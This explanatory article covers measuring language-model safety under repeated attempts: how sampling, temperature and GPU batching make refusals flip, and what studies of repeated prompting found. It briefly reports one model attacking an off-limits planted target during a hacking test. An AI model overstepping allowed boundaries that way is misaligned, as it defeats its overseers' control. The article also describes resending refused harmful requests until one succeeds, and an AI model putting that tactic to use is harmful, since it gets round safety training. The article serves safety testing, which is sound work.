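# Testing whether a language model's safety behaviour holds across repeated attempts and sessions

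## What does a single safe response tell us about a model?

Repeated safety testing means running the same input through a language model many times and counting how often the response breaks a safety rule. Language models run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as agents, which are systems that let a model act through tools such as a web browser, a database or a code editor. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and the usual way to check that training is to send each request in a test set once or a few times and record the responses.

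A model can refuse a request and then answer the same request on the next try. One response is a sample from a range of possible responses, and simple probability shows how little we can learn from it.

### How a model produces a response

Models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, the model gives every token in a fixed vocabulary a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Separate software, called the decoder, uses those probabilities to pick one token and adds it to the text. The model then scores the vocabulary again with the longer text as input, and the process repeats until the response ends.

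*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a toy case in which a customer-support agent has only four possible next tokens. Looking up the order has a probability of 63.7%, escalating the case 20.2%, asking a clarifying question 14.2% and denying the request 1.9%. A decoder that draws at random in these proportions will usually look up the order, but about once in fifty runs it will deny the request, even though the customer, the message and the model are the same.

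The *temperature* setting controls how closely the draws stick to the favourite. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the token's probability is

exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The toy figures above are for T = 1. At T = 0.5 the order lookup rises to 86.9% and the denial falls to about 0.1%. At T = 2 they stand at 45.3% and 7.9%. Greedy decoding, also known as temperature zero, skips the draw and always takes the most probable token.

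When the decoder picks tokens at random, it uses a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is fully determined by a starting number called the *seed*. The model will write the same response again if the seed, input and computing conditions are all the same. Commercial services rarely keep all of these fixed, so even greedy decoding can give different answers on different runs.

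One different token early in a response changes the text that every later token depends on, so small differences grow. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10^93 possible twenty-token continuations. Every input therefore has a probability distribution over whole responses, and for a harmful request that distribution can include both refusals and harmful answers.

### Refusals, red teams and judges

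After a model learns to predict text, its developer trains it to behave as an assistant. In this stage, Anthropic aimed to make Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 behave in line with the values in a written constitution, according to their *System Card* (2026). Safety training is the part of the process that teaches a model what to decline, and a response that declines is called a *refusal*. Some safe responses do more than refuse, for instance by steering the user towards harmless help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the safe completion rate as its main measure for such cases. This is the share of cases in which neither the response nor the model's actions break OpenAI's policies.

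Refusal training is only one layer of protection. OpenAI also runs classifiers to detect abuse while the system is in use, and checks for misuse afterwards. Testing the model alone therefore measures something different from testing the finished product.

A *red team* attacks a system to find its weaknesses. NIST, the US standards institute, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often together with its developers. Much of the work is writing jailbreaks, prompts built to get around refusal training. Trajectory Labs, one of the outside firms that tested Claude Fable 5.1, spent roughly 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to make it reproduce known software exploits, but did not get a complete working exploit from that model alone.

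A red team usually produces a list of things that went wrong. Turning that list into a failure rate requires defining what to count. An *attempt* is one response, or one complete agent run, that is judged safe or unsafe. A *session* is one whole conversation or agent run, including any history or memory it starts with. Ten attempts in ten fresh sessions are a different test from ten attempts in one long conversation. A *failure* is an attempt that breaks the safety rule under test. The *judge* is the person, classifier or language model that labels each attempt according to that rule.

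The tester has to define what counts as a failure before the test starts, because the result can depend on that definition. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) ran 90 risky prompts 100 times each on several models at temperature zero. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model, gave harmful responses in 1.3% of attempts. Its failure rate rose to 7.8% when Broadwater also counted non-refusals and incoherent text as failures.

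### The failure rate behind one response

Write p for the *per-attempt failure rate*: the probability that a single attempt on a given input, under stated conditions, is a failure. The conditions matter a good deal. Anthropic sent Claude Fable 5.1 harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Through the programming interface, with no added instructions, the model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of them. On the claude.ai website, where Anthropic adds its own standing instructions to each conversation, the share was 99.53%. The underlying model was identical, and failures were about eleven times rarer. (Both figures are averages over many requests, so neither is the p of any particular one.)

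When a request is sent to a model only once, the observed failure rate is either 0 or 1, as Broadwater points out, whatever the model's actual probability p of giving a harmful answer. If p is 0.2, the model is poorly protected against that request, yet it has an 80% chance of looking safe in a single test.

Strictly, one safe response rules out only p = 1, meaning that the model always fails on that request. Statisticians often reject a hypothesis if it would make the observed result less than 5% likely. By that standard, one safe response excludes only failure rates above 95%. It barely helps distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails once in a hundred attempts, since the first is only about 1.01 times as likely to produce a safe response.

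Testing each of 1,000 different inputs once can give a decent estimate of the average failure rate over those inputs. But failure rates may differ greatly from one input to the next, and a single attempt per input can't distinguish the inputs that reliably produce safe responses from those that did so by chance.

### At least one failure in N attempts

Repeating the test makes small failure rates visible, and the arithmetic is short. The chance that one attempt is safe is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not alter the chances for another, then the chance that all N are safe is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The only alternative to N safe attempts is at least one failure, so

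P(at least one failure in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.01, a single attempt has a 1% chance of failing. Over 10 attempts, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, and over 100 attempts it is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. It reaches 50% at the 69th attempt, even though the chance of failure on each attempt stays at 1%.

| Per-attempt failure rate | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
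|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |

The table also shows how often a tester will miss a failure. Ten attempts will usually produce at least one unsafe response to the request with p = 0.2, but at p = 0.01 there is about a 90% chance that all ten responses will be safe. Even 100 attempts at p = 0.01 will produce no unsafe responses 37% of the time.

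Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) observed this sort of accumulation in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They sent 50 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2-7B, a small and fairly old open model. With one response per request, a judge built on another language model found no harmful answers. With 100 responses per request at the same temperature, the judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, and an informal manual check found one for about 42%. They suggest that safety training may suppress harmful answers without ruling them out, but they leave this as a hypothesis because some of the extra failures could be incoherent text that the judge misclassified as harmful.

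The formula assumes that attempts are independent and share the same p. This is a sensible first model for fresh sessions with an unchanged request and ordinary sampling. With a fixed seed and fixed computing conditions, however, a hundred repeats produce the same response and add no information. If an attacker reads each refusal and rewords the request, the attempts no longer share the same p, and the attacker may do much better than the formula predicts. Broadwater treats independence as a working approximation, noting that shared server conditions could make outcomes correlated and the resulting estimates look more precise than they are.

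### What a demonstration proves

People often argue about model safety from examples. Someone posts a harmful answer, and someone else replies that the model refused when they tried it. Both may be telling the truth, but we can't learn much about p from either example.

A single failure shows that the model can fail, provided the transcript is genuine and the judge labelled it correctly, and no number of later refusals can change that. This may be all a red team needs if it is looking for vulnerabilities to fix. But a single failure doesn't show how often the model fails. By the same 5% standard as before, one failure in one attempt excludes only failure rates below 5%, and published failures seldom come from one attempt. Someone who tries 100 times against a model with p = 0.01 has a 63% chance of getting at least one failure to post, and the post will look just like one from a model that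 fails every time. To tell the two apart, readers need to know how many attempts went unposted.

A single safe response is compatible with every failure rate below 100%, so it doesn't show how often a model fails. It proves less than a single unsafe response, which at least shows that the model can fail. A long run of refusals is much better evidence, but only about the conditions tested. In one test, OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted an easier, off-limits target in the surrounding test system. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use. It is still good evidence of a large difference between the two models in that particular situation.

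### Three questions about the same refusal

Even a well-measured p is hard to interpret unless the evaluator states which question it answers. NIST makes a related point about accuracy scores, which evaluators often report as one number that could describe performance on either a fixed benchmark or the wider population of similar questions. It can be similarly unclear whether a refusal is meant as evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use, how well it resists determined attack, or how consistent it is.

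A company that serves a model to the public can estimate how many failures its users will run into. If users send Q requests with per-attempt failure rate p, the expected number of failures is Q × p. On Broadwater's 90 prompts, counting only harmful content, this comes to about 5,361 failures per 100,000 requests for Gemma 3N E4B, a small Google model, and 1,262 for GPT-OSS 20B. These figures apply only to risky requests, which most people do not send. OpenAI likewise cautions that error rates on its own difficult test sets do not represent average traffic. If one request in 10,000 is risky and the model fails on 1% of those, a service that handles 100 million requests a day should expect about 100 failures a day. The company should use this estimate to decide whether the harm from ordinary use is tolerable or whether an additional filter is justified.

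Average failure rates don't capture the risk from a determined attacker, who picks a risky request, resends it after each refusal, and keeps whichever response is useful. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a study of how refusals vary under random sampling, identifies such repeated querying as a practical vulnerability. The relevant measure is the chance of at least one failure in the number of attempts the attacker can make. OpenAI scores one of its jailbreak tests this way, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe assistance in every attempt allowed. These results can inform how many retries a service should allow before it intervenes, and whether refusals can be the main defence against a severe harm. If a single harmful answer is enough to do the damage, a 1% failure rate per attempt is not reassuring, because a simple script can send the request a hundred times.

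Somebody who builds a product on a model may instead worry about whether it will make the same decision tomorrow that it made today. If the probability p of an unsafe response stays fixed and attempts are independent, two attempts on the same input receive different labels with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 32% when p = 0.2 and peaks at 50% when p = 0.5. It is zero when p = 0, but also when p = 1, where the model is consistent and always unsafe. A consistent model can therefore still have a high failure rate, but consistency also matters to a business deciding whether an agent may issue refunds without a person checking each one.

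A single refusal is also weak evidence that a repair worked. If a model had a 20% chance of answering a request harmfully before retraining, it would probably refuse on the next attempt even if the retraining changed nothing. A developer who finds a harmful answer, retrains the model and sends the request only once more may therefore see a refusal and wrongly conclude that the problem is gone.

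## Why can the same request be refused once and answered the next time?

Most of the difference between one attempt and the next comes from the random sampling of tokens. For a harmful request, the first few tokens sampled usually matter most, because they largely determine whether the model refuses or helps.

### Two openings with close scores

Suppose that only two tokens can start the response to some borderline request. One opens a refusal and the other opens a helpful answer. Let g be the refusal token's score minus the other token's score. The softmax, which is the formula that turns scores into probabilities, then reduces to

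P(comply) = 1 / (1 + exp(g / T)).

If the refusal token scores 3.0 and the compliant token scores 2.5, the gap g is 0.5. At temperature T = 1, the decoder starts to comply in 1 / (1 + e^0.5), or 37.8%, of attempts. The table lists this probability for other gaps and temperatures.

| Gap in scores | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26.9% | 37.8% | 43.8% | 0% |
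| 2 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.00001% | 0.03% | 1.8% | 0% |

A request with a gap of 0.5 sits near the refusal boundary, and its outcome flips often at temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 2. With a gap of 8 the request is a clear case. At T = 1 it goes wrong about once in 3,000 attempts, so a tester who tries it ten times will almost certainly see ten refusals. (Over 1,000 attempts there is still a 28% chance of at least one compliant opening.)

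Requests near the boundary are also more sensitive to small disturbances. A small shift in the gap changes P(comply) by roughly P(1 − P)/T times the shift, and this effect is largest when the two openings are equally likely. At T = 1, a shift of 0.1 changes the probability by about 2.3 percentage points when the gap is 0.5, but by 0.003 points when the gap is 8.

Many decoders trim the list of possible tokens before drawing one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) treats p = 0.9 as typical of chat products. Trimming can hide a failure completely. With a gap of 3 at T = 1, the refusal token has a probability of 95.3%, so top-p sampling at p = 0.9 keeps only that token and the decoder never draws the compliant one. Without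 trimming, a service would start to comply with the same request about once in 21 attempts.

### How the first tokens commit the rest

For some small models, it is quite close to the truth to picture just two possible openings, one leading to a refusal and the other to an answer, although real models can open a response in thousands of ways. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) pools repeated responses from two open models to questions about hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.1-8B, the token "I" opened most refusals and almost none of the compliant answers, which most often began with "The" (31.2%) or "To" (28.2%). In Qwen3-8B, "I" and "As" (from "As a language model") separated refusals from compliant answers in the same way.

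The opening of a response has so much influence because a language model tends to continue whatever it has begun. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, measured this tendency in two Llama models before any safety training. For 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a written refusal and a written harmful answer, they recorded the probability the model gave to each successive token. In both refusals and harmful answers, that probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then stayed high. Even a model without safety training can therefore finish a refusal once it has been given the first words.

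Their mathematics suggests why safety training leaves the later tokens of a refusal mostly unchanged. Training adjusts the score a model gives each token, but when the model is already almost certain of a token, changing its score barely changes its probability. The later words of a refusal are easy to predict, so they provide little training signal, and training mostly changes the opening. Qi and colleagues had reported the pattern itself in 2024. The proof assumes the model is nearly certain of the later tokens, but their measured probabilities were often around 0.5, so the evidence supports a weaker version of the argument.

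Newer training methods affect later parts of the response. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged training method raised the average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0, measured as a difference in log probability. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the user's intent before it gives a decision. The effect of this training spreads across the assessment and is strongest near the decision.

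Some responses also comply in the first clause but refuse later. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) identifies 31 prompts for which this happened. The refusal came after a median of 22 tokens, and within 64 tokens for 30 of the 31. A judge that read only the first sentence would mislabel such responses.

### When the model reasons first

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the decoder samples that reasoning one token at a time, like any other text. Hydari and Iqbal caution that ordinary sampling over a longer text can explain why two reasoning traces differ, so the difference need not mean that the network has a hidden mechanism for choosing between lines of thought. In a safety test, sampling during the reasoning may therefore settle, well before the visible answer begins, whether the model refuses or complies.

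*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examines how each sentence of a model's reasoning affects whether it refuses. The paper cuts a reasoning trace after each sentence, has the model write the rest ten times from each cut, and scores the results with an automatic grader of harmful compliance. It focuses on prompts where the outcome clearly depends on the reasoning. For each of these prompts, the scores had a standard deviation of at least 0.43 across all of the model's responses, but the average standard deviation among responses that shared the same reasoning was at most 0.03.

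If every score were 0 or 1, a standard deviation of 0.43 would mean that roughly a quarter of the responses got the less common score. So on these prompts the model often reached opposite outcomes when it reasoned afresh, but answered almost identically when it started from the same finished reasoning. Because of how the prompts were selected, the figures don't show how common this pattern is. A tester still needs to let the model redo its reasoning on every attempt, because saving one trace and regenerating only the final answer could hide nearly all of the variation.

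### What still varies at temperature zero

Greedy decoding removes the random draw. If computers did exact arithmetic, a model at temperature zero would give one fixed response to each input. But computers round numbers, and rounding can make a sum depend on the order of the additions.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that many language models use. The next number after 1 that bfloat16 can represent is 1.0078125. Suppose a computer adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets about 0.0043, which is more than half the distance from 1 to 1.0078125, so adding 1 gives a result that rounds up to 1.0078125. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and the same happens when it adds 0.0027. In FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps, both orders give the same answer.

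A model's token scores come from many long sums. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each sum into parts, computes them in parallel and then combines the results. Servers also process several users' requests together in a *batch*, because this is faster. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains that the way low-level GPU routines, known as kernels, split a sum depends on the batch size. A different number of requests on the server can therefore change the order of addition, and with it the last digits of the scores.

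In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post on the research blog *Connectionism*, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified changing batch sizes as the main cause of varying answers at temperature zero. In passages that Willison (2025) quotes, they point out that a typical pass through a language model often has no additions that depend on which parallel GPU thread finishes first, although the threads' unpredictable order had been a common explanation for the variation. The same batch gives the same result each time, but batch size changes with the load on the server, so other users' traffic can alter the response to a tester's request.

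He's group proposed *batch-invariant* kernels, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models, have adopted the approach, but it can be slow. In one test by Gond and colleagues, a server handling eleven requests normally produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the requests required deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and the speed fell to 415. *Vosti* (2026) also notes that the kernels cannot compensate if the server's scheduler or its store of earlier computations supplies them with different inputs.

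### Near-tied tokens

The numerical disturbances are tiny, so they change a greedy choice only when the top two tokens are almost tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran texts through a small Qwen model one at a time and then in batches of 32. Across 32,640 token choices, batching changed the top token in 62 cases, or 0.19%. In all 62, the top two scores had been less than 0.05 apart, although only 4.3% of all choices were that close. Running each text alone a second time changed nothing, so batching was the cause.

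In one run reported by Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same question, "have" was at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead and the rest of the text differed too.

The position of the near-tie in the response also matters. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again with changing batches. The two versions of each response typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but diverged almost immediately after the first difference. If a model's first few tokens determine whether it refuses, most of these differences come too late to affect the outcome.

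Differences in hardware and batch size have more chances to change a model's answer when it reasons at length. Yuan and colleagues tested models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On a set of competition mathematics problems in bfloat16, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, compared with 1.71 points for a non-reasoning model of similar size. Refusals may be more or less stable than these mathematics results.

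### Precision, hardware and hosting

Coarser number formats round more heavily, so they produce more changes. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared formats on one model and one GPU, batching changed 320 of the 32,640 token choices in bfloat16, 45 in the finer float16 format and none in FP32. However, running everything in FP32 takes about twice the memory and computation.

Hardware and exact input length also affect whether the output changes. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the operation behind the changes on NVIDIA GPUs gave identical results on Apple hardware. In another test on an NVIDIA GPU, batching changed over half of the token choices for 384-token inputs at batch sizes of 8 and 16. For 512-token inputs, it changed none at any batch size they tried. A tester who used only 512-token inputs could wrongly conclude that the system was deterministic.

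Mixture-of-experts models add another possible source of variation. These models send each token through only some of their internal sub-networks, or "experts". Hydari and Iqbal note that in a working service, the routing can depend on which other requests are in the batch and on how the system balances its load, so it can vary even if it isn't random.

Hosting providers may run the same model with different software, number formats and hardware. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which benchmark scores moved by as much as 16.6 points when only the serving software changed. The paper's own experiments sent requests one at a time to prevent interference from other traffic. Answers could still change when the server reused stored work on the beginning of a prompt, because the reuse altered how many tokens the server processed in one pass. Joshi and colleagues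 point out that providers can also replace a model without changing its name, in which case the tester would be comparing two different models.

### How often does batching change a refusal?

Most research on numerical variation measures changes in text or benchmark scores. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, asked how often batching changes a safety decision. The paper combines four studies, all at temperature zero, and compares safety prompts with ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions.

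The initial study covered 31,410 scored results from three small models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Automatic scoring found that the safety label changed in 0.51% of cases, against 0.14% for the ordinary questions. Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent changes and found that only 17 were real. The other 46 were scoring errors, such as a reworded refusal that the scorer had misread. Correcting for these errors lowered the estimated rate to about 0.16%, or one case in 600. Before the correction, the results had suggested that batching affected safety more than other behaviour. The corrected rate is approximate because only one person did the review.

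The second study extended the test to 15 models and 127,224 records. The share of safety labels that changed ranged from 0.00% to 2.39% across models. The apparent bias against safety disappeared, with safety labels changing 0.94 times as often as labels on the ordinary questions. Among the changes with a clear direction, 159 went from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. The type of safety training had no detectable connection with how often a model's labels changed. How often batching changed the model's text at all was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.909. This study used automatic scoring without the manual correction, so even the 2.39% may include many false changes.

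Kadadekar next tested whether the other requests in a batch affect the safety of a model's response. Across 14,250 records there was no overall effect, although the study could reliably detect only effects of 4.7 percentage points or more. Of 31 changes with a clear direction, 28 were towards unsafe behaviour. That imbalance is worth following up, but 31 changes is a small sample, and Kadadekar could confirm that the requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases.

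Kadadekar's final study tested the cause directly by rerunning 55 cases whose labels had apparently changed in the initial study, all on one type of GPU. With standard vLLM, 22 of the 55 labels changed. With batch-invariant kernels, none did, and the text of the responses didn't change either. This is strong evidence that the order of addition caused the changes in that set-up. The result is a poor guide to how often such changes happen in general, because Kadadekar had picked the cases for their instability.

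Batching can therefore turn a refusal into an answer, but its effect is small compared with that of sampling. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's bfloat16 test, 99.9% of the disturbances to the gap between the top two scores were no larger than 0.375. If the refusing opening again scores 2 higher than the complying one, such disturbances would almost never reverse their order, so greedy decoding would refuse nearly every time. Sampling at T = 1 would start to comply in 11.9% of attempts.

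Numerical noise also affects sampling, by slightly changing the probabilities the decoder draws from. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured these changes in four models on NVIDIA and Huawei hardware. The changes were significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and much smaller near 0 and 1. Clear refusals are therefore also less affected by this source of variation.

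### Why a fixed seed or temperature zero isn't enough

A tester can try to remove this variation by fixing the seed or setting the temperature to zero. Some current models no longer let the user choose a temperature, and even where a service offers these controls, they may not remove all the variation. According to Joshi and colleagues, OpenAI has provided a seed setting and a code that helps users notice changes to the underlying system, but has promised only "mostly consistent" behaviour.

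Even perfect control over randomness would not show whether a model's safety behaviour holds across repeated attempts, because a fixed seed selects one of the many responses the model could give, and users will get others.

Greedy decoding also follows a single path, which may be unrepresentative. Joshi and colleagues show that if the greedy response to a request is safe, a greedy test detects no risk from that request, however likely a harmful response is under sampling. In the two-option example, the model refuses every time under greedy decoding, even when it complies in 37.8% of attempts under sampling. They argue that greedy tests systematically underestimate risk, but their supporting tables contain simulated values, so the claim depends mainly on the probability argument.

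Greedy decoding can also overstate the failure rate. Suppose three possible first tokens begin a refusal, with probabilities of 30%, 25% and 10%, and one begins a compliant answer, with a probability of 35%. Greedy decoding always picks the compliant token because it is the most likely. If each response continues as it began, the model would comply in 35% of sampled attempts, but a greedy test would show a failure rate of 100%.

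Hydari and Iqbal recommend fixed settings for checking whether a change in behaviour came from the prompt, the software or the model, and for replaying an incident from complete logs. But to estimate how often users will encounter a failure, a tester needs new random samples at the settings users get. Joshi and colleagues call the relevant standard *distributional reproducibility*, meaning that individual responses may differ, but the frequency of each kind of outcome should stay the same when someone repeats the test.

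## How often do safety decisions change when a request is repeated?

When small open models receive the same harmful request 20 times, their safety label changes at least once for 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model (Larsen, *The Instability of Safety*, December 2025, revised October 2026). Broadwater tested fewer prompts but repeated them up to 100 times. There is less evidence on larger models, and much of it comes from tests unrelated to safety.

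### Twenty attempts at each of 876 requests

Larsen sent 876 harmful requests from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four models with between 7 and 12 billion parameters, without using any jailbreak. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, classified each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

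Gemma 3 12B flipped on 18.4% of the requests, Qwen 2.5 7B on 26.3%, Llama 3.1 8B on 27.3% and Qwen 3 8B on 27.7%. These rates depend on the number of attempts. A request that gets an unusual label 5% of the time has a 23% chance of flipping within five attempts and a 64% chance within 20. Larsen's figures are therefore not directly comparable with those from a test that ran each input twice.

A flip rate treats a request with one odd response in 20 the same as one that splits down the middle. To separate them, Larsen defines a Safety Stability Index (SSI) for each request:

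SSI = (number of responses with the most common label) / (number of responses)

One request for copyrighted text drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones, so its SSI, the share of responses in the most common category, is 11/20, or 0.55. Larsen calls a request unstable if its SSI is below 0.8, which was true of 6.7% of requests for Gemma and 12.0% for Qwen 2.5. The index measures how consistent the responses are, not whether they are safe. A request that a model answers harmfully all 20 times has an SSI of 1, and one with 16 refusals and 4 harmful answers has an SSI of 0.8, which still counts as stable.

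The next table gives the share of requests that flipped across the five seeds at a single temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

On average, the flip rate rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1, though Qwen 3's rate changed little above temperature 0.3. Yet full compliance with harmful requests was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, perhaps because some responses there were too incoherent to be useful.

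### Unstable requests cluster in a few categories

Copyright requests were by far the least stable. Larsen identified 112 of them by keyword, and 89.3% were unstable, with an average SSI of 0.568. The unstable share was 22% for hacking and 20% for misinformation, and none of the 15 self-harm requests was unstable. Larsen attributes this to safety training that gives clear guidance on self-harm but not on whether reproducing a song or a book passage counts as harm.

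The exact shares are a little doubtful because together they imply about 132 unstable requests, more than Larsen's overall figures allow for any one model, unless the keywords put some requests in two categories. But the gap between copyright and every other category is too wide for this to matter much. Because of that gap, an overall flip rate depends heavily on the mix of requests, so a red team testing for help with weapons can't assume that a quarter of its prompts will flip because a quarter of Larsen's did.

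In an exploratory analysis, decisions were slightly more stable for requests with openly alarming words such as "bomb" and slightly less stable for requests of several sentences. Within each model, the requests that drew more compliance were also less stable, which Larsen interprets as inconsistency on borderline cases. But some of that correlation is arithmetic, because if a model refuses nearly everything, any compliant answers will lower the SSI.

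### Partial answers and judge noise

Many safety tests use only two labels, safe and unsafe. When Larsen rescored the responses with these two labels, the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 17.8% with partial answers counted as unsafe, and to 11.4% with partial answers counted as safe. So for more than half of the requests that flipped, the model never moved into or out of full compliance. The 11.4% figure is the relevant one for a red team that worries only about complete harmful answers.

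Some flips come from the judge. Larsen had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the responses of two of the models, and the two judges agreed on 89.1% of them. Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate was 32% under the second judge, compared with 27.3% under Claude. When Larsen kept only the responses on which the judges agreed, the flip rate for the two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. As Larsen warns, this drop doesn't measure judge error, because borderline responses are the ones judges disagree about, and removing them also removes real changes in the model's behaviour. (Judges can differ much more than this: in the 100-repeat test by Nguyen and colleagues, unchanged requests succeeded 50% of the time under a language-model judge and 100% under a search for refusal phrases.)

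Responses that match character for character allow a cleaner check, because any difference in their labels must come from the judge. At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to 643 requests, and Claude labelled only one of those sets inconsistently. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to 154 requests, and Claude labelled nine of those sets inconsistently. Judge noise alone therefore caused at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature zero. At the same rate across all 876 requests, noise would produce about 51 of the 81, but identical responses may be easier or harder to judge than the rest. Larsen ran Claude at its default temperature of 1, which probably made its labels less consistent. The low-temperature rows of the table are therefore the least trustworthy, at least for Qwen 2.5.

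### Is one sample enough?

Larsen also asks how many attempts a tester needs, using Llama 3.1 8B and the second judge. Larsen compares smaller samples with the majority label among a request's 20 responses. A single response matched that label 92.5% of the time, a majority of three 95.1% and a majority of ten 97.8%. For tests at a fixed temperature, Larsen compares a single response with the majority of five seeds. The two matched 98.7% of the time at temperature zero but only 90.3% at temperature 1. Based on these results, Larsen recommends at least three attempts per request, with more at higher temperatures and ten or more for deployment decisions.

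The 92.5% single-sample agreement is the mean stability index (SSI) across all requests. If 11 of a request's 20 responses carry the majority label, a response picked at random carries it with probability 11/20, which is that request's SSI. The larger samples also come from the same 20 responses that set the majority, so agreement has to reach 100% at 20 attempts, regardless of how the model would respond on a 21st.

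A more serious problem for safety testing is that a majority label discards minority failures. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some request 40% of the time. The majority of its answers will be safe in about 65% of tests with three attempts, and in about 98% of tests with 101 attempts. Extra attempts therefore make the tester more confident in a "safe" label that hides a 40% failure rate.

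When failures are rarer, such as a request that gets a harmful answer 5% of the time, three attempts will produce the correct majority label, "safe", in 99% of tests but will include a harmful answer in only 14%. Even ten attempts will include one in only 40% of tests. Larsen's advice is suitable for sorting requests into those a model usually refuses and those it usually answers, but poor for finding rare failures.

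The study also estimates how many attempts an attacker would need to get a compliant answer. For 454 combinations of request and model, at least one of the 20 responses was fully compliant. Within that group, the median expected wait for a compliant answer was two attempts, and 69% would yield one within five. These figures overstate how effective retrying is overall, because they exclude every combination that produced no fully compliant response in 20 attempts, and that leaves out most of the hard cases. For example, a model that complies with a request 1% of the time will usually not do so in 20 attempts.

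### A hundred attempts at each of 90 prompts

Broadwater aims to measure failure rates directly. The method, Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing, is based on how engineers test electronic parts. Waiting for parts to fail in normal use can take years, so engineers test them many times under heat, high voltage or vibration, which expose weaknesses sooner. Broadwater similarly samples a model's responses repeatedly and varies the sampling temperature or the prompt's wording. Because a model doesn't wear out, the method treats each response as a separate trial.

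The 90 prompts came from the AIR-BENCH 2024 test set, five from each of 18 risk categories. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. Broadwater ran each prompt 50 times at temperature 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8, in addition to the 100 runs at temperature zero.

For comparison, Broadwater tested the prompts in the usual shallow way, with three responses each at temperature zero. A safe response scored 1, one that neither refused nor gave clear harmful help scored 0.5, and a harmful or incoherent one scored 0. GPT-OSS and Gemma had nearly the same average scores, 0.989 and 0.978. Over 100 attempts per prompt, however, GPT-OSS failed 7.8% of the time and Gemma 19.5%. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing can hide large differences in reliability.

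The contrast is real, but repetition can't explain all of it. Gemma already lost twice as many points as GPT-OSS on the shallow test, though their scores of 0.978 and 0.989 look alike. Repeating a prompt also shouldn't change the average much, since three attempts at each of 90 prompts estimate the same quantity as 100 attempts, only less precisely. Yet applying the shallow test's scoring to the labels from the 100-attempt test gives about 0.876 for Gemma and 0.924 for GPT-OSS. Chance is unlikely to explain drops that large, so the two tests probably differed in some other way as well, perhaps in how the judge applied the scoring.

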